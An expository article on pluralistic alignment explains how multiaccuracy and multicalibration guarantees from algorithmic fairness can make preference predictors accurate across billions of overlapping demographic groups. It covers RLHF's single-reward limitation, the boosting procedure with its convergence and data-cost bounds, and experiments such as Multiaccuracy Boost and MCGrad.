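# Guarantees for many overlapping groups as a model for pluralistic alignment

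## Disagreement among users and the number of overlapping groups

Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that serve people whose values and preferences differ. One approach comes from algorithmic fairness, a branch of computer science that studies how automated predictions and decisions treat different groups. Researchers in that field have developed methods for training a single predictor that is accurate on each of billions of overlapping groups, such as women, people over 50, and religious women over 50. The best known of these guarantees is multicalibration, which means that within every group, outcomes given a 70% probability, for example, happen about 70% of the time. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended a related guarantee from prediction to choosing a language model's responses.

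The usual way of training language models on human judgements offers no such protection, because it fits one scale of quality to everybody.

### One reward for people who disagree

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two candidate responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model, a function that gives each response a score, to these choices, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

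$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Fitting finds the rewards $r$ that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula does not include the annotator. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so the fit treats a lasting disagreement between two people the same way as one person's inconsistent choices.

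Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators genuinely disagree, a reward fitted to unlimited data, with pairs drawn uniformly at random, ranks responses by their Borda count. This score from voting theory is the average probability that an annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking can differ from majority rule, because it can pass over a response that beats every other one head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. It can also differ from a ranking by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers are 80% high-income. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

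Suppose, hypothetically, that high-income students get a benefit of 0.4 from reading the grant information and 0.5 from other content, while low-income students get 1.0 and 0.2. The average benefit is 0.52 for the grant information and 0.44 for the other content. But if each student picks what benefits them more, the grant information loses the 80% of comparisons made by high-income students, and the fitted reward places it $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ below the alternative. If low-income students instead got a benefit of 0.3 from the grant information, its average would drop to 0.38 and leaving it out would be the better policy, but every comparison would come out the same. No algorithm could distinguish the two populations using this data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method always recovers the ranking by average utility.

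If people choose erratically between responses they rate about equally, their choices are more consistent when their preferences are strong, so this noise provides some information about intensity. Brodkey and colleagues note that even then, average choice probabilities do not necessarily determine average utilities.

### Measured disagreement

The Pell Grant case is hypothetical, but *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far real groups differ and whether the difference persists after training. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the survey platform Prolific. Each person rated an uncensored chatbot's responses to five gender-related prompts on five scales: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings. When several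 people rated the same response on the same scale, their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, though this count includes pairs as close as "agree" and "strongly agree".

Ali and colleagues then ran a regression to separate the effect of each trait from the others. The statistically significant differences, as the regression tables in the extended version of the paper (2025) give them, are these:

| Raters | Compared with | Scale | Odds ratio |
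|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Black | White | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Black | White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

An odds ratio of 0.82 means that if 50% of women would call a response toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating responses 18% less toxic, which makes the gap sound larger than it is. Their abstract also gives 27.9% as the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness, but that figure is for sensitivity. Ratings did not differ significantly between participants living in Germany and the United States on any scale.

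The team fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was about 5 points higher with liberal feedback than with conservative feedback, and also about 5 points higher with White feedback than with Black feedback. This happened even though conservative and Black participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness. A likely reason is that lenient raters mark fewer responses as deficient, which gives the model less to correct.

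The gaps are small, but all seven models showed the same pattern. How the team combined conflicting ratings mattered more. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 0.242 on the team's scale, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating and 0.039 for training only on unanimous cases. Few cases were unanimous, so a lack of data may partly explain the 0.039. A lack of data explains the majority-vote result less easily, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per response and cut toxicity by 0.229.

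They also measured agreement within each group, which matters for choosing which groups to look at. Agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity, so women disagreed among themselves, as did conservatives. Narrower groups might agree more, but the sample soon has too few people in each. It included 138 Black participants and 208 on the conservative side, so if the two traits were independent, about 26 people would have had both.

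### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave the field its standard vocabulary. They call a system pluralistic if it can represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives. This is a weaker commitment than value pluralism in philosophy, the view that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one. They distinguish three forms of pluralistic system, which can be illustrated with a question from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, about whether the city should expand car-free streets.

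- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents the whole range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep current access. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant share of people would agree with it.
- **Steerable pluralism.** The model takes a perspective as an extra input and answers faithfully from it. With an instruction to put people with limited mobility first, it explains what that priority implies for the streets.
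- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If residents split 50/30/20 over the three options, so do the model's answers over many runs.

All three forms carry risks that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. A badly drawn range of reasonable answers creates false balance, a broadly defined perspective can lead to stereotyping, and a model that gives each answer as often as a population does will also repeat that population's popular harmful opinions. They also found signs that ordinary alignment training works against the distributional form. On questions from international opinion surveys, the distance between Llama 2 (13B)'s answers and US respondents' answers rose from 0.37 before this training to 0.53 after it (0 means identical distributions). The distance rose for nearly all the models they tested, which are now several generations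 old.

Wu and Bodhwani add that none of these forms is a definite target until someone specifies whose preferences count. Suppose two equally large groups answer a question with two options, and 80% of the first group choose answer A, compared with 20% of the second. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong by 60 percentage points on each. It still matches the overall rate of 50% exactly, because the underestimate for one group cancels the overestimate for the other. Checking groups separately can expose such errors, but what this reveals depends on which groups are chosen.

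### Groups, and how errors hide between them

A *group* is a set of people defined by a function $g$ that takes a person's recorded features $x$ and returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The *group mass* is the share of the population that belongs to the group, $\Pr(g(x) = 1)$. A *group class* is the collection of all the groups that a guarantee covers. Usually a type of rule defines the class, because there are too many groups to list. Groups may overlap, and a person normally belongs to many.

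*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) showed why a short list of groups is not enough. In its example, a population divides evenly and independently by race (Black or white) and gender (male or female), and a classifier gives a favourable decision only to Black men and white women.

| Share with a favourable decision | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
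| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, yet the inequality between combinations of race and gender is as large as it can be. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It can arise without bad intent, and in their experiments standard learning methods produced similar violations on real datasets.

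Their example concerns equal treatment, but group averages can hide prediction errors in the same way. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and that all the Black men and white women approve of a response while nobody else does. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance of approving is correct on average for men, for women, for Black people and for white people, but it is off by 50 percentage points for each of the four combinations.

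The class therefore has to include the combinations, and there are many of them. For example, a predictor of whether a person approves of a given response might use 20 yes-or-no attributes for each person, such as being over 50, being religious, living in a city or having children. A rule can require each attribute, exclude it or ignore it. That gives $3^{20} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$ groups, about 3.5 billion, including the whole population, whose rule ignores every attribute. The general formula in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) gives one fewer because it leaves out the whole population. Kearns and colleagues cite a real example of such rules, Facebook's hate-speech policy, which journalists described in 2017 as protecting any group definable by a combination of protected attributes.

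Each person belongs to $2^{20}$ of these groups, a little over a million, because for every attribute the rule can either match that person's value or ignore it. A developer cannot simply use one model per group, because each person can receive only one prediction. Complete profiles of 20 answers do not overlap, so a developer could fit a separate model to each, but there are over a million profiles too. If the attributes were independent and evenly split, each attribute that a rule fixes would halve the group's size, and a survey of a million people would contain about one person per profile. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the same shortage of data per group in fairness audits, where European practice may call for checks on several thousand subgroups.

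### Why some class must be chosen

No imperfect predictor can be accurate on every possible set of people, so the guarantee has to be limited to chosen groups. Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 people a 70% chance of approving, and 700 of them approve. If their records are identical, no predictor could have done better. Yet the 300 who disapproved are also a set of people, and on that set the average prediction is 70% while the approval rate is zero. Kearns and colleagues point out that anyone can accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the people it misclassified, a set that can be identified only after the results are in.

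*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, gives a similar example about weather. A forecaster gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The mayor complains that the forecast was unfair to the two sunny days. But nothing distinguished those days in advance, so nobody could have known to forecast a lower chance of rain for them.

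Defining groups by recorded features rules out these cases, because people with identical records always fall into the same groups, but it still allows too many groups. With 20 binary attributes, there are $2^{20}$ profiles. If a rule can be arbitrarily complex, it can include or exclude each profile separately, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible groups. Some of these groups contain only one profile, so being accurate on all of them would require estimating each profile's approval rate separately, from about one respondent each.

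Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the class in two ways. The rules must be simple enough to compute within a stated limit, for instance combinations of four attributes or small decision trees, and each group must hold at least some minimum share of the population. In the 20-attribute example, rules that fix at most four attributes define 87,441 groups, each containing at least one sixteenth of the population if the attributes are independent and evenly split. Every group in such a class must be protected, including groups unrelated to race, gender or any other legally protected trait.

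However, a large group can fall outside the class because its rule is of the wrong type. To extend the race-and-gender example to all 20 attributes, suppose that everyone with an even number of yes answers approves of a response, everyone else disapproves, and the prediction is again 50% for everyone. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, the average prediction is right for every combination that ignores at least one attribute, which is all but about a million of the 3.5 billion groups. Yet the prediction for each person is off by 50 points. Human preferences are unlikely to follow so strange a rule, but an auditor checking small combinations of attributes would never find the failure. Adding the rule "an even number of yes answers" to the class would reveal it at once, in a group that makes up half the population.

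## Multiaccuracy and multicalibration, and the procedure that achieves them

The group class determines which groups a predictor has to be accurate on, but not what accuracy on a group means when nobody can be sure whether a given member will approve. Researchers mostly use two definitions. *Multiaccuracy* compares the average prediction in a group with the share of its members who approve. *Multicalibration* makes this comparison separately for each predicted value. One simple procedure, with small changes, achieves both.

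### The two definitions

Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability that a person with recorded features $x$ approves of a response, and let $y$ be 1 if the person approves and 0 otherwise. Write $\mathcal{G}$ for the group class. The predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,f(x) - y \mid g(x) = 1\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G},$$

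where $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid g(x)=1]$ is the average over the group's members. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the average prediction in every group must be within 5 percentage points of the approval rate.

Errors can still cancel inside a group. Suppose half of a group gets a prediction of 0.9 and approves at a rate of 0.7, while the other half gets 0.3 and approves at 0.5. Both predictions are off by 0.2, but the average prediction and the overall approval rate are both 0.6, so the predictor satisfies multiaccuracy on this group with zero error.

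Multicalibration rules this out by looking only at people who receive the same prediction $v$:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid g(x) = 1,\ f(x) = v\,] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G} \text{ and every } v.$$

In the example, the condition fails at both values, because 70% of the people given 0.9 approve and 50% of those given 0.3 approve. Changing the 0.9 predictions to 0.7 and the 0.3 predictions to 0.5 satisfies the condition.

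In practice, too few members of a group may receive the same prediction for the comparison to be reliable. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore sort predictions into narrow intervals, and their definition exempts up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group from the comparison.

Papers also define the tolerance differently. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) defines multiaccuracy as $|\mathbb{E}[g(x)(y - f(x))]| \le \tau$. This average is over the whole population and counts non-members as zero, so a group's bias is weighted by the group's size. With $\tau = 0.01$, predictions for a group that makes up 5% of the population can be off by up to 20 percentage points on average. The definitions above divide by the group's mass, so a small group gets the same protection as a large one.

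### Between the two

Multiaccuracy is cheaper to achieve, but it can hold for a predictor that is useless. Suppose 75% of city residents and 25% of country residents approve of a response, the two groups are equally large, and the class contains both groups and the whole population. A predictor that also uses some other feature could behave like this:

| Residents | Share of population | Prediction | Approval rate |
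|---|---|---|---|
| City | 25% | 1.0 | 50% |
| City | 25% | 0.5 | 100% |
| Country | 25% | 0.5 | 0% |
| Country | 25% | 0.0 | 50% |

The average prediction is 0.75 in the city and 0.25 in the country, matching the actual approval rates. But half of the people at each of the three prediction values approve, so the prediction alone gives no information about whether a person approves. Knowing only where a person lives is enough to guess correctly 75% of the time.

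Casacuberta and colleagues proved that if some rule in the class is right more than 75% of the time, then predicting approval whenever $f(x)$ exceeds one half also beats chance. For example, a rule that is right 90% of the time guarantees that this predictor is right at least 80% of the time. They also proved that below 75%, multiaccuracy gives no such guarantee.

Adding ordinary calibration over the whole population fixes this. It requires, for example, that everyone given a prediction of 1.0 approves. If a predictor is both multiaccurate and calibrated overall, its guesses are at least as accurate as those of the best rule in the class, and this combination is little harder to achieve than multiaccuracy alone. It is still weaker than multicalibration, because predictions can be miscalibrated within a group as long as the errors cancel across the population.

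### What multicalibration still permits

Suppose everyone in a group gets a prediction of 0.6, but half the group approves at a rate of 0.9 and the other half at 0.3. The group's overall approval rate is 0.6, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated on it. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) makes the same point about whole populations. Predicting the overall average for everyone and predicting each person's true probability are both perfectly calibrated, although the second is far more useful.

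If the two halves are themselves groups in the class, the prediction of 0.6 is off by 30 points on each, and multicalibration would require the predictor to give them different predictions. If they are not in the class, the predictor may keep giving both the same prediction.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had a case like this in mind when they proposed the stronger guarantee. A lender could give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability might be right on average for the community, but the members who would reliably repay would get no loans. Protecting them requires a class that contains a rule identifying them, and records detailed enough to apply that rule.

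### Why the groups never conflict

Even with billions of overlapping groups, the requirements cannot contradict each other, because one predictor satisfies them all. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true approval rate among people with recorded features $x$. Group membership depends only on $x$, so in any group, the members with $p^*(x) = v$ have an approval rate of $v$, for every value $v$. So $p^*$ is multicalibrated with a tolerance of zero for any class of groups.

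Adding a group to the class therefore shrinks the set of acceptable predictors but never empties it. The argument covers only predictions of approval, and two groups can still want different responses.

Multicalibration also takes the data as given. If the records show only which community each person belongs to, $p^*$ is the community's average, and the lender's uniform prediction is the best available. If past discrimination lowered a group's repayment rate, $p^*$ reflects that too, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not correct this.

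Nobody knows $p^*$, but the guarantees require much less than estimating it for every profile. Multiaccuracy with zero tolerance means that the error $f - p^*$ averages to zero over every group in the class. Casacuberta and colleagues describe this geometrically as $f$ and $p^*$ having the same projection onto the space that the groups span. The two can still differ on individual profiles, as long as the differences average to zero over every group.

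### Search, correct, repeat

The procedure of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reaches such a predictor without estimating $p^*$. They credit the version for multiaccuracy to earlier work in complexity theory by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009). It runs as follows:

1. Predict 0.5 for everyone.
2. Search the class for a group whose average prediction differs from its approval rate by more than $\alpha$.
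3. Add the difference to the prediction of every member, and move any result below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat until the search finds no such group.

Because groups overlap, correcting the predictions for one group can make them less accurate for another. Suppose a population divides evenly by age and religion, and the class contains only two groups, people over 50 and religious people. The tolerance is 0.02. The last column gives the average squared difference between the predictions and the true rates.

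| Step | Over 50, religious | Over 50, not religious | 50 or under, religious | 50 or under, not religious | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0600 |
| Raise over-50s by 0.3 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0150 |
| Raise religious people by 0.05 | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.0138 |
| Lower over-50s by 0.025 | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.0134 |
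| True approval rate | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0 |

The second correction pushes the over-50s' average 0.025 too high, and the third corrects this. By then the average for religious people is 0.0125 too low, which is within the tolerance, so the procedure stops. Neither group contains younger people who are not religious, so their prediction is still 0.5, although only 30% of them approve.

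### Why it stops

In principle, corrections that upset one another could go on forever. The table's last column shows why they do not: it falls at every step. The proof follows this quantity, the average squared distance to the truth,

$$D(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^*(x) - f(x))^2\bigr].$$

Suppose the search finds a group of mass $m$ whose approval rate exceeds its average prediction by $b$, which may be negative. The procedure adds $b$ to each member's prediction. For a member with error $e = p^*(x) - f(x)$, the squared error changes from $e^2$ to $(e - b)^2$, a reduction of $2be - b^2$. The average of $e$ over the group is exactly $b$, so the average reduction among members is $2b^2 - b^2 = b^2$. Nobody else's prediction changes, so over the whole population

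$$D(f_{\text{before}}) - D(f_{\text{after}}) = m\,b^2.$$

Moving a prediction back into the range from 0 to 1 can only bring it closer to $p^*$, which always lies in that range.

For a group of mass 0.05 with a bias of 0.1, the reduction is $0.05 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0005$. If every prediction starts at 0.5, no squared error can exceed 0.25, so $D$ starts at 0.25 or less. Since $D$ cannot fall below zero, the procedure can make at most $0.25 / 0.0005 = 500$ such corrections. More generally, if every group has mass at least $\gamma$, it makes at most $1/(4\alpha^2\gamma)$ corrections. A developer needs only approval rates to run the procedure, since the truth is used only to bound the number of corrections.

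The bound does not depend on the number of groups. In the earlier 20-attribute example, with a tolerance of 0.1, 400 corrections are enough for all 87,441 groups, each of which has mass at least one sixteenth.

These counts assume exact approval rates, but a real procedure estimates them from a sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow for a sampling error of up to a quarter of $\alpha$ in the smallest groups. Each correction still achieves at least three sixteenths of the progress, so the limit rises from 500 to 2,666.

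For multicalibration, the procedure searches over *cells* instead of whole groups. A cell contains the members of one group whose current predictions fall in the same interval of width $\lambda$. The procedure skips cells that hold less than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of their group, shifts the predictions in any other cell that is off by more than $\alpha$, and at the end replaces the predictions in each interval with their average. In the earlier example of a group with predictions of 0.9 and 0.3, the multiaccuracy procedure would change nothing, but this one lowers the first to 0.7 and raises the second to 0.5.

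The same proof applies, but cells can be much smaller than groups. With $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the smallest cell that counts has mass $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$. Correcting it may reduce $D$ by only 0.000005, so the limit is 50,000 corrections instead of 500. Every correction also moves people between intervals, so the cells the procedure checks later depend on what it found earlier in the same data. Reusing that data safely requires special statistical methods.

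### Replacing the list with a learning algorithm

Only the search in step 2 uses the group class. The correction takes one group and the size of its error as input, and the proof that the procedure stops requires only that the error was large enough. A developer can therefore change how the search works without changing anything else.

A program can check each group in turn if the list is short. With billions of groups that is too slow, but a learning algorithm can do the search instead. The procedure computes the *residual* $f(x) - y$, the prediction minus the outcome, for each person in the sample. If predictions for some group are too high, residuals in that group are positive on average, so the group's membership rule helps to predict them. Finding a rule that predicts the residuals is an ordinary learning problem.

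The algorithm it calls for is a *weak agnostic learner*. Whenever some rule in the class predicts the labels clearly better than chance, this learner finds a rule that does slightly better than chance, and it assumes nothing about how the labels arise. Its answer $h(x)$, a score between −1 and 1, need not correspond to any group in the class. The proof still works. If $\mathbb{E}[h(x)(f(x) - p^*(x))]$ is at least $\tau$, then subtracting $\tau h(x)$ from each prediction lowers $D$ by at least

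$$2\tau \cdot \tau - \tau^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2] \ge \tau^2.$$

For multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues run the learner once for each prediction interval, setting the labels of everyone outside the interval to zero. They also prove the converse, that any efficient algorithm for multicalibration yields an efficient weak agnostic learner, so the search can be as hard as learning.

Multiaccuracy has a simpler route, which *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes. Write the predictor as a weighted sum of group memberships, $f(x) = \sum_g \lambda_g\, g(x)$, and choose the weights that minimise the average squared error, as in linear regression. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which means

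$$\mathbb{E}[\,g(x)\,(y - f(x))\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

This is multiaccuracy with no error, so ordinary regression provides it for every group that has its own variable in the model. For larger classes, gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding one small correction after another, can approach the same minimum without listing every group.

### The size of the final predictor

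A predictor that is accurate on billions of groups might be expected to be enormous. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that it need not be. For any group class and any true probabilities, however complicated, some multicalibrated predictor has a circuit of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{s}{\alpha^4 \gamma}\right).$$

A circuit is a network of elementary logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, a standard measure of how much computation a function takes. Here $s$ is the size of a circuit that decides whether a person belongs to a given group, $\alpha$ is the tolerance, and $\gamma$ is the smallest group mass in the class. The $O$ means the formula holds up to a constant factor.

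The bound follows from the stopping proof because the finished predictor is a record of the corrections. To make a prediction for a new person, it starts at 0.5 and goes through the corrections in order. It adds a correction's recorded shift if the person belongs to that correction's group and the current prediction lies in its interval. Each correction takes about $s$ gates plus some arithmetic. If the intervals are as wide as the tolerance, the number of corrections is at most of order $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$.

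That expression does not depend on the number of groups. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, it equals 200,000. Halving the smallest group mass doubles it, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 16.

The procedure can also start from an existing model's predictions instead of 0.5. Each correction moves the predictions closer to the truth, so protecting groups should not make the model much less accurate. The theorem gives a looser guarantee than this reasoning suggests, since it only ensures that the final squared distance to the truth exceeds the original model's by less than $6\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ that allows an increase of 0.6, although predicting 0.5 for everyone never gives a squared distance above 0.25. The bound is therefore informative only for tolerances of a few hundredths or less.

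### Multiaccuracy Boost

In 2018, the Gender Shades study had just reported that commercial face-analysis systems classified gender up to 34 percentage points less accurately for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. A customer who wanted to correct such a system could not retrain it or look inside. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) designed Multiaccuracy Boost, a version of the procedure for someone who can only query a classifier and label a small set of examples.

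The procedure first divides the inputs into those that the original classifier labels positive and those it labels negative. In each round, a simple learning algorithm, the auditor, tries to predict the residual from the input's features. It does this on fresh data, once for all inputs, once for the positives and once for the negatives. The division lets the auditor look for the causes of false positives and false negatives separately. If none of the three patterns it finds has a correlation above $\alpha$ with the residual, the procedure stops. Otherwise, the procedure takes the strongest pattern and multiplies the odds of each affected prediction by $e^{-\eta h(x)}$, where $h(x)$ is the auditor's score and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 1$ and a score of 0.5, a prediction of 0.80 drops to about 0.71.

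The proof that the procedure stops has the same form as before, but uses a different measure of progress. Kim and colleagues track the cross-entropy loss, which is large when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. Each round lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/16$, and the loss cannot fall below zero.

They also proved a property they call "do no harm". Take any group of mass at least $\gamma$ that the auditor checks, and choose the tolerance so that $\alpha \le \beta\gamma$. Then

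$$\text{final error rate} \le 3 \times \text{original error rate} + 4\beta.$$

If the original classifier misclassifies 2% of a group and $\beta$ is 0.01, the final error rate for that group is at most 10%. This guarantee is weak, and Kim and colleagues describe the bound as very pessimistic.

For their main experiment, they trained a gender classifier on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs and corrected it using two other collections, LFW+a and PPB. LFW+a was demographically similar to the training data. PPB, which came from Gender Shades, was balanced by gender and skin colour but left only 855 images for auditing. The auditor used a compressed numerical representation of each image and had no labels for race or skin colour.

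Two further experiments used tabular data. One predicted whether people in a US dataset earned more than $50,000 and used 3,017 people for auditing. The other used real health records from 40,000 people in the UK Biobank and an artificial disease whose relation to the records differed by age and sex. In both, Kim and colleagues withheld the attributes that defined the groups they later tested.

| Experiment | Group | Original error | After Multiaccuracy Boost | Alternative method |
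|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (LFW+a) | Women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Faces (LFW+a) | Men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Faces (PPB) | Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Faces (PPB) | Darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Income | Everyone | 19.3% | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| Income | Black women | 4.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Disease | Everyone | 18.9% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| Disease | Older women | 36.8% | 26.5% | 37.6% |

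For faces, the alternative was to retrain the network's last two layers on the audit data, which requires access to the model's internals. For income and disease, the alternative was to train a separate model for each of four groups on the same small sample.

Error rates fell substantially in the groups where they had been highest. But men's error rate on LFW+a rose from 0.7% to 3.2%, which doesn't fit well with the paper's summary that groups with high accuracy were not significantly affected. Because men made up 79% of those images, the overall improvement was small. The paper reports a fall from 5.4% to 4.1%, but its figures for men and women, weighted by their share of the images, give a final rate of 4.9%. Retraining worked better than Multiaccuracy Boost on both face datasets, except when audit data was very scarce.

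In the other two experiments, separate models did worse overall than the single original model. Splitting a few thousand people into four groups left each model with little data, whereas Multiaccuracy Boost could use the whole sample for every correction. Some of its success may also reflect weak starting models, a possibility that Kim and colleagues raise.

The lower error rates also don't follow from multiaccuracy alone, which limits average bias but does not directly limit how many individuals a classifier gets wrong. The paper proves a link between multiaccuracy and error rates only where some function in the class closely tracks the correct labels within the group.

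The auditor could help groups it had no labels for because the image features contained some information about group membership. On PPB, the images it scored as most affected in the first round all showed women. After one correction, they all showed darker-skinned women. When the auditor instead used features from the second-to-last layer of the gender classifier, the final error rate for darker-skinned women was 17.0% rather than 12.5%.

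### From faces to preferences

Later systems extended the search with a learning algorithm to multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses in hundreds of production models. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that sums many small trees, each fitted to the errors that remain. The trees take the model's current prediction as an extra feature, so a single branch can isolate a cell such as religious people over 50 with predictions between 0.6 and 0.7. The developer lists the features that matter and doesn't have to define the groups.

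Each round of corrections changes the predictions and therefore the cells, so the trees have to be fitted again. On four large datasets this took between 20 and 35 rounds. On 6 of the study's 11 datasets, the multicalibration error was more than twice as high when the system stopped after one round. Too many rounds cause overfitting, so the system stops when its loss on held-out data no longer improves. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) later proved that this kind of method converges, with the smallest update in the first $T$ rounds shrinking at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The paper's experiments confirmed the need to stop early.

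Averaged over the 11 datasets, MCGrad cut the multicalibration error by 56.1% on a large, automatically generated collection of groups, compared with 1.4% for the 2018 procedure. The gap is this large partly because the 2018 procedure needs a list of groups, and the lists in the study held fewer than 15. On the listed groups, MCGrad cut the error by 54% and the 2018 procedure by 36%. In live tests at Meta, Tax and colleagues found that MCGrad significantly outperformed the existing calibration method on 24 of 27 models.

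*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to a task close to predicting approval. Developers often use a language model as a judge that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers from their own family of models. Each bias amounts to miscalibration on a group of comparisons, rather than a group of people. One such group is all comparisons in which the first answer is longer. The CaLLM method corrects the judge's confidence across many such groups at once. On five preference benchmarks, it reduced the multicalibration error and improved the judge's predictions.

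Text has no ready-made columns for attributes, so the correcting algorithm works only from a numerical representation of each comparison. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* proves that part of the bias that can remain on a group is the product of how much of the judge's error the representation misses and how much of the group's membership it misses. This part is small if the representation captures either the error or the membership well. If it captures neither, a judge can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be wrong by 50 points on a group that makes up a fifth of all comparisons. Adding the group's membership as an explicit feature removes this source of error, but only for groups that someone has identified.

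## The cost in data and in computation

To guarantee accuracy on billions of groups, a developer needs enough people to measure each group and enough computing time to find the groups where the predictor is wrong. As the number of attributes rises, the computing time grows much faster than the number of people needed. Going from 20 attributes to 40 less than doubles the number of people needed from each group, but it multiplies the number of groups to search by 3.5 billion.

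### Why many groups need little extra data

Suppose a developer wants to know the approval rate in every group to within 5 percentage points. For one group with $n$ sampled members, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the chance of an error larger than $t$ at no more than $2e^{-2nt^2}$. With $N$ groups, the chance that at least one estimate is off by that much is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2Ne^{-2nt^2}$, however much the groups overlap. To keep this below 5%, each group must have

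$$n \ge \frac{\ln(40N)}{2t^2}$$

members in the sample. Only the logarithm of the number of groups matters, because the chance of error falls exponentially as members are added. For $t = 0.05$ the formula gives:

| Groups to check | Number of groups | Members needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 1 | 738 |
| Combinations of up to 4 of 20 attributes | 87,441 | 3,014 |
| All combinations of 20 attributes | 3.5 billion | 5,133 |
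| All combinations of 40 attributes | 12 billion billion | 9,527 |

Each respondent counts towards every group they belong to, so the developer does not have to recruit 5,133 new people for each group. A random sample only has to be large enough for the smallest group. That takes about 513,000 people if the smallest group is 1% of the population, and about 5.1 million if it is 0.1%. Small groups are therefore a much bigger obstacle than a large number of groups. The 3.5 billion combinations include a million complete profiles that do not overlap, so they cannot all reach 1%, and a sample of 513,000 is large enough only for those that do.

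Kearns and colleagues note the same logarithmic growth and extend the result to infinite classes, such as all groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes exceeding a threshold. For these classes, the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are, replaces the logarithm. For weighted sums of $d$ attributes, the VC dimension is $d + 1$.

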